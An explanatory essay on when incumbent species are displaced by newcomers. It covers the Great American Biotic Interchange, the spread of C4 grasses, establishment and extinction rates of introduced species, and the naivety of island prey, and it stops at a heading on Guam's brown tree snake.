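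Flowering plants may have had to evolve further traits before they could diversify quickly. *Non-equilibrium dynamics and floral trait interactions shape extant angiosperm diversity* found that they diversified fastest when their flowers combined petals, few stamens and left-right symmetry. In simulations of their history, a median of 71.5 million years passed before the first lineage had all three. Fewer than 40% of living species have this combination, although the model predicts it will eventually become the most common.

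In other cases the environment had to change. Wagner (2017) describes latent traits, by-products of other adaptations that become useful only when conditions suit them. In a possible example of changing opportunities, *Habitat-specific temporal variation in the pace of fish diversification* (2026) links an abrupt increase in diversification among some freshwater and shallow-water fishes to a sharp warming 56 million years ago, which changed the food available on the bottom and may have removed competitors.

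The key innovation hypothesis is hard to refute when a lineage diversifies long after the innovation evolved. *Does evolutionary innovation in pharyngeal jaws lead to rapid lineage diversification* sets out a check for wrasses and parrotfishes, two groups with specialised throat jaws. If most of their species belong to young branches that began diversifying long after the jaws evolved, the jaws are a weak explanation for the number of species. A supporter of the hypothesis can answer that the jaws were necessary but led to diversification only once conditions were right. That answer could fit any outcome unless researchers name the conditions and check them separately. *Evolutionary and environmental drivers of dry‐season deciduousness in a legume genus* (2026) did part of this by testing whether the effect of shedding leaves changed 15 or 7 million years ago, when particular dry habitats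 spread in tropical America.

In grasses, a well-dated innovation became widespread long after it first evolved, and the plants that had it then displaced others. Some grasses use C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf and works especially well in hot, bright places when the air contains little carbon dioxide. It evolved more than 20 times among grasses, first about 30 million years ago. But the chemistry of ancient soils and grazing animals' teeth shows that C4 grasses came to dominate large areas only between about 8 and 3 million years ago. Drier seasons and more frequent fires probably helped them, since grass regrows after a fire much faster than trees do.

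In the warm regions where they spread, C4 grasses replaced woodland and C3 grasses, which use an older form of photosynthesis. The incumbents lost a great deal of territory, but C3 grasses still dominate cool grasslands, where C4 photosynthesis gives little advantage.

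## The Great American Biotic Interchange

When North and South America joined about three million years ago, their mammal faunas met and species spread in both directions, an event biologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange. It is more informative than a single takeover, such as the spread of C4 grasses, because many lineages crossed and some failed. Fossils give much less support than they once seemed to for the account long given in textbooks, that northern mammals defeated weaker southern ones.

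### Two faunas and a land bridge

South America had been mostly isolated for more than 50 million years. Its mammals included sloths, armadillos, anteaters and opossums, as well as rodents and monkeys whose ancestors had come from Africa. It also had several groups of hoofed plant-eaters that are now extinct, including the notoungulates and litopterns. Its main mammalian predators were the sparassodonts, relatives of marsupials, which lived alongside flightless terror birds several feet tall. North America had repeatedly received animals from Asia. It had cats, dogs, horses, camels and gomphotheres, which were relatives of elephants.

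*Different mammals, same structure* (Shupinski, Craffey and colleagues, 2025) dates the first land bridge to as early as 10 million years ago, but it lay so low that the sea kept flooding it. By three million years ago, uplift had permanently separated the two oceans. A few animals crossed before then. Ground sloths had reached Florida by about 10 million years ago, and relatives of raccoons were in South America by 7.3 million years ago, according to *Neotropical mammal diversity and the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Carrillo, Forasiepi and colleagues, 2015). Fossils from the Amazon basin may show that tapirs, peccaries and gomphotheres were in South America about nine million years ago. The fossils' age is disputed, partly because rivers in the region mix deposits of different ages, and no other South American site that old has these animals.

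The outcome was lopsided. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry*, report that 45% of South America's living mammal genera descend from northern immigrants. In North America, only 10% descend from southern ones, or 37% if Central America is included. Southern lineages did well in the tropical part of North America but poorly farther north. In Panama, 57% of today's mammals have southern origins, compared with 5% of those in a fossil fauna from the early Miocene, roughly 20 million years ago.

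In the early stages, similar numbers of families crossed each way. The imbalance appeared in the Pleistocene, which began 2.6 million years ago, when northern immigrants in the south seemed to split into many new genera while southern natives dwindled. The older explanation, from the palaeontologists George Gaylord Simpson, David Webb and Larry Marshall, was that northern mammals were better competitors because they had already competed with arrivals from Asia. Some writers also credited their larger brains. Carrillo and his colleagues pointed out in 2015 that nobody had rigorously tested whether competition caused the imbalance.

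### Four explanations for the imbalance

Carrillo and a partly different team ran such a test five years later. They considered four ways in which the south could have ended up with more immigrants than the north, and more than one could be true:

1. Northern genera were more likely to cross.
2. After crossing, they gave rise to new genera faster.
3. Southern natives died out faster.
4. Genera on both sides were equally likely to cross, but the north had more of them to send.

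The third can lead to the fourth, since a continent that loses many of its genera has fewer left to export.

The team used 19,878 fossil occurrences, 16,859 from North America and 3,019 from South America. They estimated rates with Bayesian models like those used for dogs and clams, which correct for uneven fossil collecting. The correction is very important here because in the Pleistocene a northern genus left 3.75 times as many known fossils per million years as a southern one. The team excluded the last 126,000 years, when many extinctions occurred and disproportionately affected southern animals living in the north.

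The table gives their estimates per genus per million years. Under the model, each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Period | Extinction of northern natives | Extinction of southern natives | Dispersal southwards | Dispersal northwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Miocene (11.6–5.3 million years ago) | 0.08 (0.06–0.11) | 0.17 (0.13–0.21) | 0.00 (0.00–0.01) | 0.01 (0.00–0.01) |
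| Pliocene (5.3–2.6) | 0.18 (0.13–0.23) | 0.32 (0.24–0.40) | 0.03 (0.00–0.05) | 0.03 (0.00–0.05) |
| Pleistocene (2.6–0.126) | 0.19 (0.15–0.24) | 0.18 (0.12–0.26) | 0.65 (0.48–0.84) | 0.60 (0.47–0.74) |

Dispersal rates were about the same in both directions, which counts against the first explanation. The third fits the evidence much better. The number of native genera in the south was still growing in the late Miocene, because new ones appeared at a rate of 0.21. In the Pliocene that rate fell to 0.12, while the extinction rate rose to 0.32. From the late Miocene to the Pliocene, the number of native genera fell by 52% in the south and 25% in the north.

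By the Pleistocene, the south had about half as many native genera as the north. With nearly equal dispersal rates, the north should have sent a little over twice as many genera as it received. The fossils used to compare mammal orders include about 62 northern genera in the south and 23 southern genera in the north, a ratio of 2.7. The difference in the number of native genera explains most of the imbalance, though perhaps not all of it.

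Carrillo and colleagues reject the second explanation because they found no significant difference in how fast immigrants diversified on the two continents. This is the weakest part of their case. In the Pliocene, immigrants produced new genera at an estimated rate of 0.65 in the south (range 0.23 to 1.12) and 0.30 in the north (range 0.00 to 0.72). These estimates are too uncertain to rule out a large advantage for immigrants from the north. The Pleistocene estimates, 0.32 in the south and 0.27 in the north, are much closer.

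The 52% fall is also less reliable than the extinction rates. The late Miocene interval lasted 6.3 million years and the Pliocene one 2.7 million, and a longer interval includes more genera even if the number alive at any moment stays the same. This inflates the earlier count, especially in the south, where genera were replacing one another faster. About half of the native genera sampled in late Miocene South America also come from a single rock formation in Argentina. The extinction rates avoid the problem of unequal intervals because they depend on how long each genus lasted.

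The timing of the extinctions is hard to reconcile with the idea that northern immigrants drove out the southern natives. The natives suffered their heaviest losses in the Pliocene, when dispersal was about a twentieth of its later rate. When immigrants did arrive in large numbers, the natives' extinction rate fell to 0.18, almost exactly the northern rate. Perhaps the most vulnerable natives had already died out. Still, if immigrants had been driving out the natives, the natives' extinction rate should have risen as immigrants became more numerous.

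An interval of 2.7 million years is too long to show what happened first within the Pliocene. Local evidence from the Pampas, the plains of Argentina, narrows the timing somewhat. About 3.3 million years ago, 37% of the genera and 53% of the species there died out. The losses appear just above a layer that records a meteorite impact, when the climate was becoming cooler and drier. *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* (Domingo, Tomassini and colleagues, 2020) cites work suggesting that northern immigrants entered the region gradually and were an insignificant share of its animal life when the natives disappeared.

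Some northern lineages did better than others in South America. Carnivorans (the order that includes cats, dogs, bears and raccoons) and even-toed hoofed mammals such as deer and camels each had 21 genera there in the Pleistocene. That is about six more carnivoran genera and ten more hoofed mammal genera than a random draw from the northern fauna would give. Rodents from the north had only 12 genera, about ten fewer than expected, perhaps because fossil sites are scarce in the Andes, where these rodents are now most diverse. *Phylogenomics of sigmodontine rodents (Cricetidae)* covers the largest mammal lineage to take part in the interchange, with more than 500 living species, and links the timing of its spread to cloud forests and Pliocene extinctions.

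### Sparassodonts and the carnivores that came later

The best-known claim of competitive replacement concerns the sparassodonts. They ranged from insect-eaters of about 250 grams to predators of 200 kilograms. One of the last, *Thylacosmilus*, weighed nearly 120 kilograms and had long upper canines like a sabre-toothed cat's. Sparassodonts disappeared about three million years ago and carnivorans became South America's main predators, which looks at first like another double wedge.

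Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2011), in *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America*, checked whether the two groups lived together and ate the same food. They estimated body weights from teeth and inferred diet from the proportion of a key lower molar suited to grinding. A tooth with little grinding surface indicates a diet mostly of other vertebrates. The table shows how many species they counted in successive ages and at how many sites.

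| South American age | Fossil sites | Sparassodont species | Carnivoran species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santacrucian (early Miocene) | 43 | 11 | 0 |
| Huayquerian (late Miocene) | 36 | 7 | 4 |
| Montehermosan (Pliocene) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Chapadmalalan (Pliocene) | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Vorohuean (late Pliocene) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sanandresian (around the start of the Pleistocene) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Ensenadan (early to middle Pleistocene) | 13 | 0 | 19 |

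Sparassodonts and carnivorans overlapped for several million years, but the first carnivorans were small omnivores of the raccoon family, while about 91% of sparassodont species were specialised meat-eaters. The one large omnivorous sparassodont of the period, *Stylocynus*, was much bigger than those early carnivorans and vanished more than two million years before a bear-like member of the raccoon family appeared. The first small carnivorans that lived mainly on meat arrived about 0.8 million years after the last small sparassodonts. *Smilodon*, the sabre-toothed cat from the north, arrived 1.2 to 2 million years after *Thylacosmilus* disappeared.

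*Diversity and disparity of sparassodonts (Metatheria)* suggests why the early raccoon relatives could settle in South America without displacing the sparassodonts. Nearly all sparassodonts were meat-eaters, so apparently no mammals there had a more mixed diet before the raccoon relatives arrived.

Gaps in the fossil record could conceal an overlap. Ages with more fossil sites tend to have more known predator species (correlation 0.77), and very few sites fall between the last sparassodonts and the first *Smilodon*. Prevosti and colleagues answer that collectors have worked the rich Chapadmalalan beds for more than a century and found *Thylacosmilus* there but no cats. Weasels and foxes turn up even in the poorly sampled ages that follow, and *Smilodon* is usually at least as easy to find. A long overlap is therefore unlikely in Argentina, where most of these fossils come from, but a short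 one remains possible.

The decline also began too early for carnivorans to have started it. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, applied Bayesian models to 66 sparassodont species and found that extinction had overtaken speciation by about 17 million years ago, some ten million years before carnivorans arrived. Sparassodont extinction did not increase when carnivorans arrived, and the number of carnivorans, terror birds or meat-eating opossums had no detectable effect on sparassodont speciation or extinction.

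Tarquini and colleagues propose several other causes. More sparassodont species formed when there were more kinds of rodents and litopterns to eat, and fewer died out when litopterns and small marsupial relatives were diverse. There were also links with cooling, falling carbon dioxide, changes in sea level and the rise of the Andes. But each link in the model has a weight between 0 and 1, with anything above 0.5 counted as real, and all the links with prey and climate scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The only strong link, at about 0.9, was that fewer new sparassodont species formed when many already existed. The study is therefore better evidence that the decline preceded the newcomers than of what caused it.

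The two sabre-tooths show that animals that resemble each other may not have competed. *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which *Thylacosmilus* and two species of *Smilodon* lived, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). *Thylacosmilus* scored 0.10 with *S. populator*, the species more widespread in South America. It scored 0.34 with *S. fatalis*, but all the *Thylacosmilus* fossils come from Argentina, where no one has found *S. fatalis*.

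These figures come from very few fossils. The main comparison used 12 records of *Thylacosmilus*, 10 of *S. fatalis* and 6 of *S. populator*. An analysis of all 156 records from the last five million years gave similar results, but only 20 of those were *Thylacosmilus*. Its range of climates could look narrow simply because most of the places where it lived have yielded no fossils. Climate is also only one part of a niche. Predators that tolerate the same temperatures may hunt different prey, and tooth isotopes suggest that *Smilodon* hunted in more mixed vegetation than sparassodonts had.

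### New predators, disease and climate

Northern carnivores could have harmed southern plant-eaters even if they did not compete with sparassodonts. Faurby and Svenning (2016), in *The asymmetry in the Great American Biotic Interchange in mammals*, argue that southern mammals lacked good defences against effective mammalian predators because they had not evolved alongside them, a problem that is clearer on islands. If so, the southern lineages that colonised the north should be those that were hard to catch. They found that large or tree-living southern mammals were indeed more successful in the north, while the success of northern mammals in the south was unrelated to predation risk.

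The pattern disappears if the analysis includes only living species, because most of the southern species that colonized the north died out at the end of the Pleistocene, probably because of human hunting. The analysis should include these extinct species, because they had already lived among northern predators for a long time. A more serious difficulty is that large animals also travel farther and keep warm more easily, which would have helped them spread north even if predators had no effect.

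New predators may help explain which plant-eaters flourished in South America during the Pleistocene, since the successful northern deer and camels had evolved alongside the cats and dogs that also moved south. But predation is a poor explanation for the native extinctions of the Pliocene. Large cats and most dogs appear in the southern record after the worst of those losses, and extinction did not rise once they had spread.

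Carrillo and his colleagues also mention disease. Immigrants may gain an advantage by leaving their pathogens behind. But southern animals moving north would have gained the same advantage, so this explains the imbalance only if northern animals left more pathogens behind. Northern immigrants could instead have carried infections to which southern natives had no resistance, much as grey squirrels carry squirrelpox. Fossils rarely preserve signs of infection, and there is no direct evidence for either idea.

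Climate and landscape are a better explanation, because they were changing at the right time. The Andes reached roughly their present height over large areas between 10 and 6 million years ago and blocked moist winds. Dry conditions spread, especially between 6 and 3 million years ago, and grassland and scrub replaced much of the forest. Domingo and colleagues traced the effects on diet using more than 400 samples of fossil teeth from the Pampas. C4 grasses contain a slightly higher proportion of heavy carbon than most other plants, and the difference passes into the teeth of animals that eat them. Native rodents, notoungulates and sloths began eating more C4 plants around the end of the Miocene and the start of the Pliocene, before many northern plant-eaters had arrived, so the newcomers did not cause the change. Litopterns and the relatives of armadillos mostly kept their old diets.

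The northern gomphotheres, horses and camels ate a wide range of plants, which probably helped them settle in South America. At two late Pleistocene sites, the large plant-eaters seem to have relied on different food sources. Deer browsed in woodland, while notoungulates and sloths relied more on mixed grassland. This would have allowed some native and immigrant plant-eaters to live together, as the theory of niche overlap predicts.

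Climate alone does not produce the imbalance, however. In a computer simulation of the last five million years, virtual species spread wherever the reconstructed climate allowed. Successful crossings were more common when the species started in South America, the opposite of what the fossils seem to show. Species that crossed from north to south occupied larger areas than those going the other way, so climate may have influenced how far immigrants spread. Climate could still have contributed to the Pliocene extinctions, because cooling and drying could also have harmed natives by changing their food and habitat. That remains the most likely explanation on the present evidence, though the share due to each change is unknown.

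### Southern animals in the north

Several South American lineages established themselves in North America. Ground sloths spread widely and evolved species found only there. Glyptodonts, armoured relatives of armadillos that could weigh as much as a small car, survived until the large mammals disappeared near the end of the Pleistocene. Porcupines, opossums and armadillos still live in North America. Of the 16 genera of sloths and their closest relatives in Pleistocene South America, nine also reached the north, but none of the five litoptern genera did.

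Shupinski and colleagues studied how northern communities changed as these animals arrived. They searched 126 fossil communities from western North America, dated to between 4 and 1 million years ago, for pairs of genera that occurred together more or less often than expected by chance. If one genus occurs at half of 30 sites and another at 40% of them, we would expect them to share 6 sites by chance (0.5 × 0.4 × 30). Sharing 11 would suggest that they favoured the same places or benefited from each other's presence.

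Between the earlier and later halves of the period, the number of southern genera rose from 8 to 11. Significant pairs of one southern and one northern genus increased from 37 to 63, while those between two northern genera fell from 252 to 191. But the overall mix of strong and weak associations hardly changed. The southern animals had combinations of size, diet and movement that few northern ones shared. Ground sloths, for instance, were large leaf-eaters that walked on the soles of their feet. The northern genera that died out did not resemble the southern arrivals, so competition with the arrivals probably did not cause their extinction. Shupinski and colleagues suspect that the spread of open country harmed some animals that depended on closed habitats.

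The study measures which animals occurred together, not how many of each there were, so a northern genus could have become much rarer without changing the result. The sample also excludes mammals under one kilogram. Even so, it is fairly good evidence that these newcomers established themselves without causing many extinctions. The exchange may even have made both faunas more ecologically varied. *Two major ecological shifts shaped 60 million years of ungulate faunal evolution* found that the variety of ecological roles among large plant-eaters recovered in the Americas after the bridge formed, but not on other continents.

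### An earlier exchange and the missing tropics

In the newest review, *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) date the start of the interchange much earlier still. From 325 records of dispersal in 87 studies of animals and plants, they conclude that crossings began sporadically 23 million years ago, became continuous about 15 million years ago and increased as the climate cooled, especially in the last few million years. No group moved clearly more in one direction than the other, except amphibians, for which they had only one record.

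The date of 23 million years may be unreliable. When a study gave only a geological period, Freitas-Oliveira and colleagues entered both its start and its end as dates. A crossing described only as "Miocene" would therefore count as two records, one at 23.03 million years ago and one at 5.33 million. The oldest records for mammals, birds and plants all fall at exactly 23.03 million years, so this procedure may have created some or all of them. The link with cooling is also uncertain, because fossils become more plentiful towards the present, which alone would make recorded crossings increase as temperatures fell. There is still good evidence for a long period of occasional crossings before the bridge formed, so some newcomers and incumbents lived together for millions of years before the large native losses.

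DNA also suggests a different history from the fossils. In work that Carrillo and colleagues cite, family trees based on DNA gave similar dispersal rates in both directions until about six million years ago, after which movement from south to north was 30% higher. Birds also moved mainly northwards. The two histories probably differ because living species reflect events in the tropics, while most mammal fossils come from temperate regions.

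The gap in the tropical fossil record affects nearly every conclusion about the interchange. The bridge lies in the tropics, so the earliest immigrants should appear there, yet the oldest undisputed ones come from Florida and Argentina. Between three and four million years ago, about 21 immigrant genera had appeared in the temperate fossil record of the two continents, but only about nine in the tropical one. Carrillo and colleagues calculated in 2015 that many genera remain undiscovered even at La Venta in Colombia, one of the best-studied tropical sites.

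The Pliocene collapse of southern natives may therefore have been mainly a temperate event. The rise in native diversity that preceded it does not appear in the tropical record, and tropical forests may have sheltered many lineages from the cooling and drying farther south. Cats may also have reached the tropics, and met sparassodonts there, long before they reached Argentina. There are too few Pliocene fossils from the Amazon and northern South America to tell.

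## How often introduced species drive residents extinct

Fossils from the Americas record the lineages that crossed and did well, but few of those that crossed and soon died out. Species introductions by people give a fuller record. Biologists often know when the newcomer arrived, where it came from and what already lived there. They also have far more cases. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 37,000 species have established themselves outside their native ranges with people's help, and that biologists record about 200 more each year. It was written for IPBES, a body that reviews biodiversity research for governments.

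### From arrival to harm

An introduced species must pass through several stages before it can do much damage. People transport it and release it or let it escape. It then has to establish itself, which means breeding in the wild without help, and spread beyond where it arrived. Only some of the species that spread do noticeable harm.

In 1986 the British ecologist Mark Williamson and his colleague K. C. Brown proposed what became known as the tens rule, that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes invasive. Some ecologists use "invasive" for any newcomer that spreads widely, while others, including IPBES, use it only for one that also does harm.

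Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found much higher rates of establishment and spread. People had taken only about 5% of the freshwater fish, mammal and bird species native to either continent to the other. About half of those established themselves, and about half of the established species spread, which is about 250 of every 1,000 introduced. European species did not clearly do better than North American ones, contrary to an old belief that Eurasian species are exceptional invaders.

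*Tens rule* (Jeschke and Pyšek 2018) combined 102 tests from 65 publications and found no support for the rule. On average, about 50% of vertebrates and 25% of plants and invertebrates passed each stage. Rates vary widely around these averages. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke 2008) found that mammals succeed more often than birds. The table lists Jeschke's mammal figures, taken from the blog post *Mammals better invaders than birds*, and counts of bird releases from *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*. It also includes amphibian records from *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues 2012), insect estimates from the US National Academies, and figures for garden plants from *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt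 and Drake 2011).

| Newcomers | Share that establish | Share of those that become invasive |
|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% |
| Mammals | 79% | 63% |
| Birds (1,466 releases) | 49% | – |
| Amphibians (371 introductions) | 56% | – |
| Insects, all introductions | about 10% | – |
| Insects released to control pests | about 33% | – |
| Ornamental plants in Hawaii | 5% | 34% (weeds) |
| The same, introduced more than 80 years earlier | 31% | 36% (weeds) |

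For plants, the rate at the last stage depends heavily on the place. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) tested the tens rule in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, using a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from a US climate research centre, reports that 17–25% of established plants become invasive on average, with 33% on tropical islands and 7.2% on some mainlands. Roy and colleagues give 6% for plants, compared with 22% for invertebrates and 14% for vertebrates. They count only species whose harm researchers have documented, so their figures are minimums.

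### The failures that nobody recorded

Many establishment rates are probably too high, because people notice species that settle and forget those that die out. If a few escaped finches die by winter, there may be no record of them. In *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012) compared data on these birds with an earlier study and found that unrecorded failures had inflated the establishment rate. The invasion rate was also too high, because people are more likely to report newcomers that become invasive.

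The possible size of the error is easy to work out. Let s be the true share of introductions that succeed, and suppose that every success enters the records but only a fraction r of the failures do. Then

recorded success rate = s / [s + r(1 − s)]

If the true rate is 10%, the recorded rate will be 50% when r is one-ninth, meaning eight out of nine failures went unrecorded. That is plausible for insects carried in cargo but less likely for mammals, which people often released on purpose and wrote about. Unrecorded failures could explain part of the gap between the tens rule and the vertebrate figures, but probably not all of it.

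A safer count starts from a list of everything people brought in. Schmidt and Drake had such a list for Hawaii, where people cultivated 7,866 ornamental species between 1840 and 1999. Only 420 went wild, but the share was 31% among the 815 species introduced more than 80 years before the count, compared with about 2% among later arrivals. Gardeners may have planted the older species more widely, and old lists may omit plants that soon died. Even so, time probably explains part of the difference, in which case the low rate among recent arrivals understates how many will eventually go wild.

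Introduced species are also a biased sample of all species. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015) found that people have mostly introduced mammals that reproduce quickly and keep breeding for many years. High reproductive output and greater effort by the people releasing them then helped these mammals establish themselves and spread. A few introduced species need very little help. Five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and their descendants spread across Europe within three decades.

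### Why competitors seldom finish off incumbents

A newcomer can pass every stage without driving any resident species extinct. New Zealand has 2,065 native plant species, and people have brought in about 22,000 others. Most of those survive only in gardens and on farms, but 2,069 now grow wild, slightly more than the number of native species. Yet only three native plants, about 0.15%, are known to have died out.

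The New York Times (2008) took these figures from a paper published that year by the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines, who also studied plants on six islands and island groups. Introduced plants had gone wild there at a steady pace for two centuries, and the total number of plant species had doubled. If the islands had been full, either that pace should have slowed or many native species should have disappeared. Hawaii's fresh waters show the same pattern on a small scale, with 40 new fish species and all five native ones still present.

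These gains are local. An introduced plant already lives elsewhere, so its arrival does not increase the number of species worldwide, but the loss of a plant found only on that island reduces it. The figures are good evidence that a newcomer need not displace an incumbent, but they do not show that introductions are harmless.

Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, concluded that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, even within most local communities. Predators, by contrast, were responsible for four-fifths of the vertebrate extinctions linked to introduced species, according to Sax and Gaines. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* also judges predators far more likely than competitors to eliminate natives.

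Yet introduced species harm natives more often through competition than through predation. In the IPBES assessment, competition accounts for 24% of the documented harm to native species and predation for 18%. Changes to soil, water and other features of the ecosystem account for 27%, and plant-eating for 12%. Competitors thus often harm native species without driving them extinct.

Sax's explanation is that "if you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives". But a competitor has the advantage only where conditions suit it. James Brown, an ecologist at the University of New Mexico, accepts that newcomers can push natives out of much of their habitat, but argues that the natives survive in refuges where they compete better. Red squirrels in Britain's conifer forests are an example, and the equations for niche overlap allow the same result.

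There may be exceptions when the introduced species is similar to the resident. The black rat is the only recorded cause of extinction for two species of Galápagos rice rat. It could well have competed with them for food, although introduced rats also carry diseases.

### Extinctions still to come

The usual reply to New Zealand's three extinctions is that it is too early to count the losses. A species may survive long after it can no longer maintain its numbers, and ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt. A plant species with a million individuals that lost 1% of those remaining each year would take almost 1,400 years to get down to the last one. At 5% a year it would take about 270 years, which is still longer than most introduced plants have been in New Zealand.

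Field evidence for such a debt comes from California, where European grasses have confined many native plants to small patches of ground that suit the grasses poorly. In 2013 Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine combined observations there with a model of how plants die out in some patches and recolonise them from others. The grasses had shrunk the patches, which reduced the natives' seed production, and had made it harder for seeds to travel between patches. Some of the natives now seem unlikely to persist, but extinction could take hundreds of years. These extinctions are the model's prediction from the worsened conditions, and nobody has observed them.

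*Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (Downey and Richardson, 2016) gives other reasons why clear cases are scarce. Researchers often lack suitable data or have not watched for long enough, and land managers who control invasive plants may be preventing these extinctions. Seeds can also survive in the soil after the last visible plant has died, so it is hard to tell when a species went extinct.

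Brown points to much older invasions, in which any delayed extinctions have had time to happen. About 3.5 million years ago, many molluscs from the North Pacific spread through the Arctic into the North Atlantic. Native diversity in the Atlantic did not fall significantly, and total diversity rose. The southern mammals that entered North America also seem to have caused few extinctions.

Anthony Ricciardi, an ecologist at McGill University, objects that modern introductions are too different from the fossil cases to compare with them. People move species much faster and to places they could never have reached, including 35 European mammals to New Zealand. Climate change and habitat loss also weaken the incumbents. This is a fair objection to using the fossil record to forecast extinctions on today's islands, but the fossil cases still show that a large influx of newcomers does not always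 create an extinction debt.

### Which extinctions count against newcomers

The IPBES assessment sounds more alarming than New Zealand's plant list. It found that introduced species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only known cause of 16%. Of the extinctions in which they were a major cause, 90% occurred on islands, and many were of animals that had never encountered predators like the introduced ones. The 60% and 16% figures are easy to confuse. *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species*, for example, gives 16% as the share of extinctions to which introduced species contributed.

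An earlier count was much lower. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that introduced species were one cause of 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions, or 32% overall. They were the only cause of 126 extinctions, about 13% of the total, according to EcoWatch's *Invasive Species Have Led to a Third of Animal Extinctions Since 1500*.

Many extinct species have no recorded cause, and leaving them out would raise both shares by the same factor. But the sole-cause share varies less between the two counts. The IPBES figure for sole causes is only slightly higher than the earlier one, whereas its figure for contributing causes is nearly double the earlier one. The counts must therefore also differ in which extinctions they include or in their standards for listing an introduced species as one of several causes.

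Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, questioned whether introduced species are generally responsible for widespread extinctions and asked for a more critical use of the evidence. Native species often decline where introduced ones become common, which is the double wedge pattern on a scale of decades. But the introduced species may be thriving in a cleared forest or polluted river where the natives would have declined anyway.

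Defenders of the usual view answered with expert reviews of particular groups, which found that introduced species had contributed to the loss of 65 of 129 extinct birds, 27 of 40 extinct North American fishes and 12 of 25 extinct mammals. These counts make it hard to dismiss introduced species as a minor cause. But they rest on experts' judgements about events that often went unobserved, so we cannot tell from them how many of the extinct species would have survived without the introductions.

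Removing the newcomer is a better test. If the native population then recovers, as red squirrels did on Anglesey, the newcomer was probably suppressing it. People have tried to eradicate introduced species on 998 islands, and 88% of the attempts succeeded. The test can't be used for native species that are already extinct.

The IPBES percentages are shares of extinct species, so they would not give the chance that a newcomer eliminates an incumbent even if every extinction were attributed correctly. If newcomers had contributed to every recorded extinction, the great majority of introductions could still have eliminated nothing. Estimating the danger requires the share of newcomers that eliminated an incumbent, or the share of incumbents exposed to newcomers that were eliminated by them.

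### Global extinction, local loss and decline

Dividing the extinction totals from the earlier count by the 37,000 established introduced species gives a rough idea of the average danger each one poses to residents.

| Recorded outcome | Number | Per 1,000 established newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers with documented harm | 3,500 | 95 |
| Newcomers that caused at least one local extinction | 218 | 6 |
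| Global extinctions with a newcomer as one cause | 300 | 8 |
| Global extinctions with a newcomer as the only cause | 126 | 3 |

The last two rows count the species lost rather than the newcomers responsible, and a few widespread predators, such as rats and cats, contributed to many of these losses. The share of newcomers that have helped eliminate a whole species is therefore probably well below 1%. The chance that a given newcomer helps eliminate a particular incumbent species is lower still, since a newcomer usually meets many incumbents.

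Local extinction, in which a species disappears from one place but survives elsewhere, is a less demanding measure. The 218 newcomers in the second row caused 1,215 documented local extinctions. This must be a severe undercount, because a species can have hundreds of distinct populations and biologists monitor few of them. Local extinctions make up 9% of the documented effects of invasive species on islands and 4% on mainlands, a much weaker contrast than for global extinctions.

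Population declines are more common than either kind of extinction, but their frequency is the hardest to estimate. About 85% of reports on how invasive species affect natives describe harm, but researchers tend to study the newcomers that cause trouble, so the figure is a poor guide to newcomers in general. The same species can also have very different effects in different places. The sea walnut, a jelly-like animal that eats plankton, ate much of the anchovies' food in the Black Sea and contributed to the collapse of their population. It also reached the Mediterranean, the Baltic and the North Sea, where no such collapse followed.

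## Island species facing predators they had never met

Introduced predators have eliminated many island species, and the usual explanation is evolutionary naivety, the lack of effective defences against a type of enemy that a species' ancestors never met. Naivety explains a good deal, but in the best-documented case, that of the brown tree snake on the Pacific island of Guam, the snake also had plenty of other food and probably could not have eliminated so many birds without it.

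### Degrees of naivety

*On lethal and nonlethal impacts of native, alien and intraguild predators* (Salo, 2009) describes three levels of prey naivety, which the ecologists Peter Banks and Chris Dickman distinguished in 2007. At the first level, prey do not recognise the predator as a threat. At the second, they recognise it but respond wrongly, for instance by freezing in front of an animal that hunts by smell. At the third, they respond correctly but the predator catches them anyway, perhaps because it runs or climbs too well.

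Newcomers, like natives, can be naive about unfamiliar predators. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* found that native clams failed to recognise the Asian shore crab, a recent arrival that eats them. The crab recognised a native predator but did not respond effectively. When researchers tethered crabs in the field for a day, predators ate every Asian shore crab but only one blue crab and one green crab.

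Land mammals and snakes rarely cross wide stretches of sea, so island birds and lizards may live without them for a very long time, which leaves them naive about such predators. Defences are a disadvantage during that time, because fleeing and hiding leave less time to feed, and large flight muscles use energy even when there is nothing to escape from. Some defences last for many generations after the predators have gone, but *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* cites evidence that prey can lose the ability to recognise predators in just 130 years. The Stephens Island wren of New Zealand had lost the ability to fly, and feral cats wiped it out within a few years in the 1890s.

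### The brown tree snake on Guam

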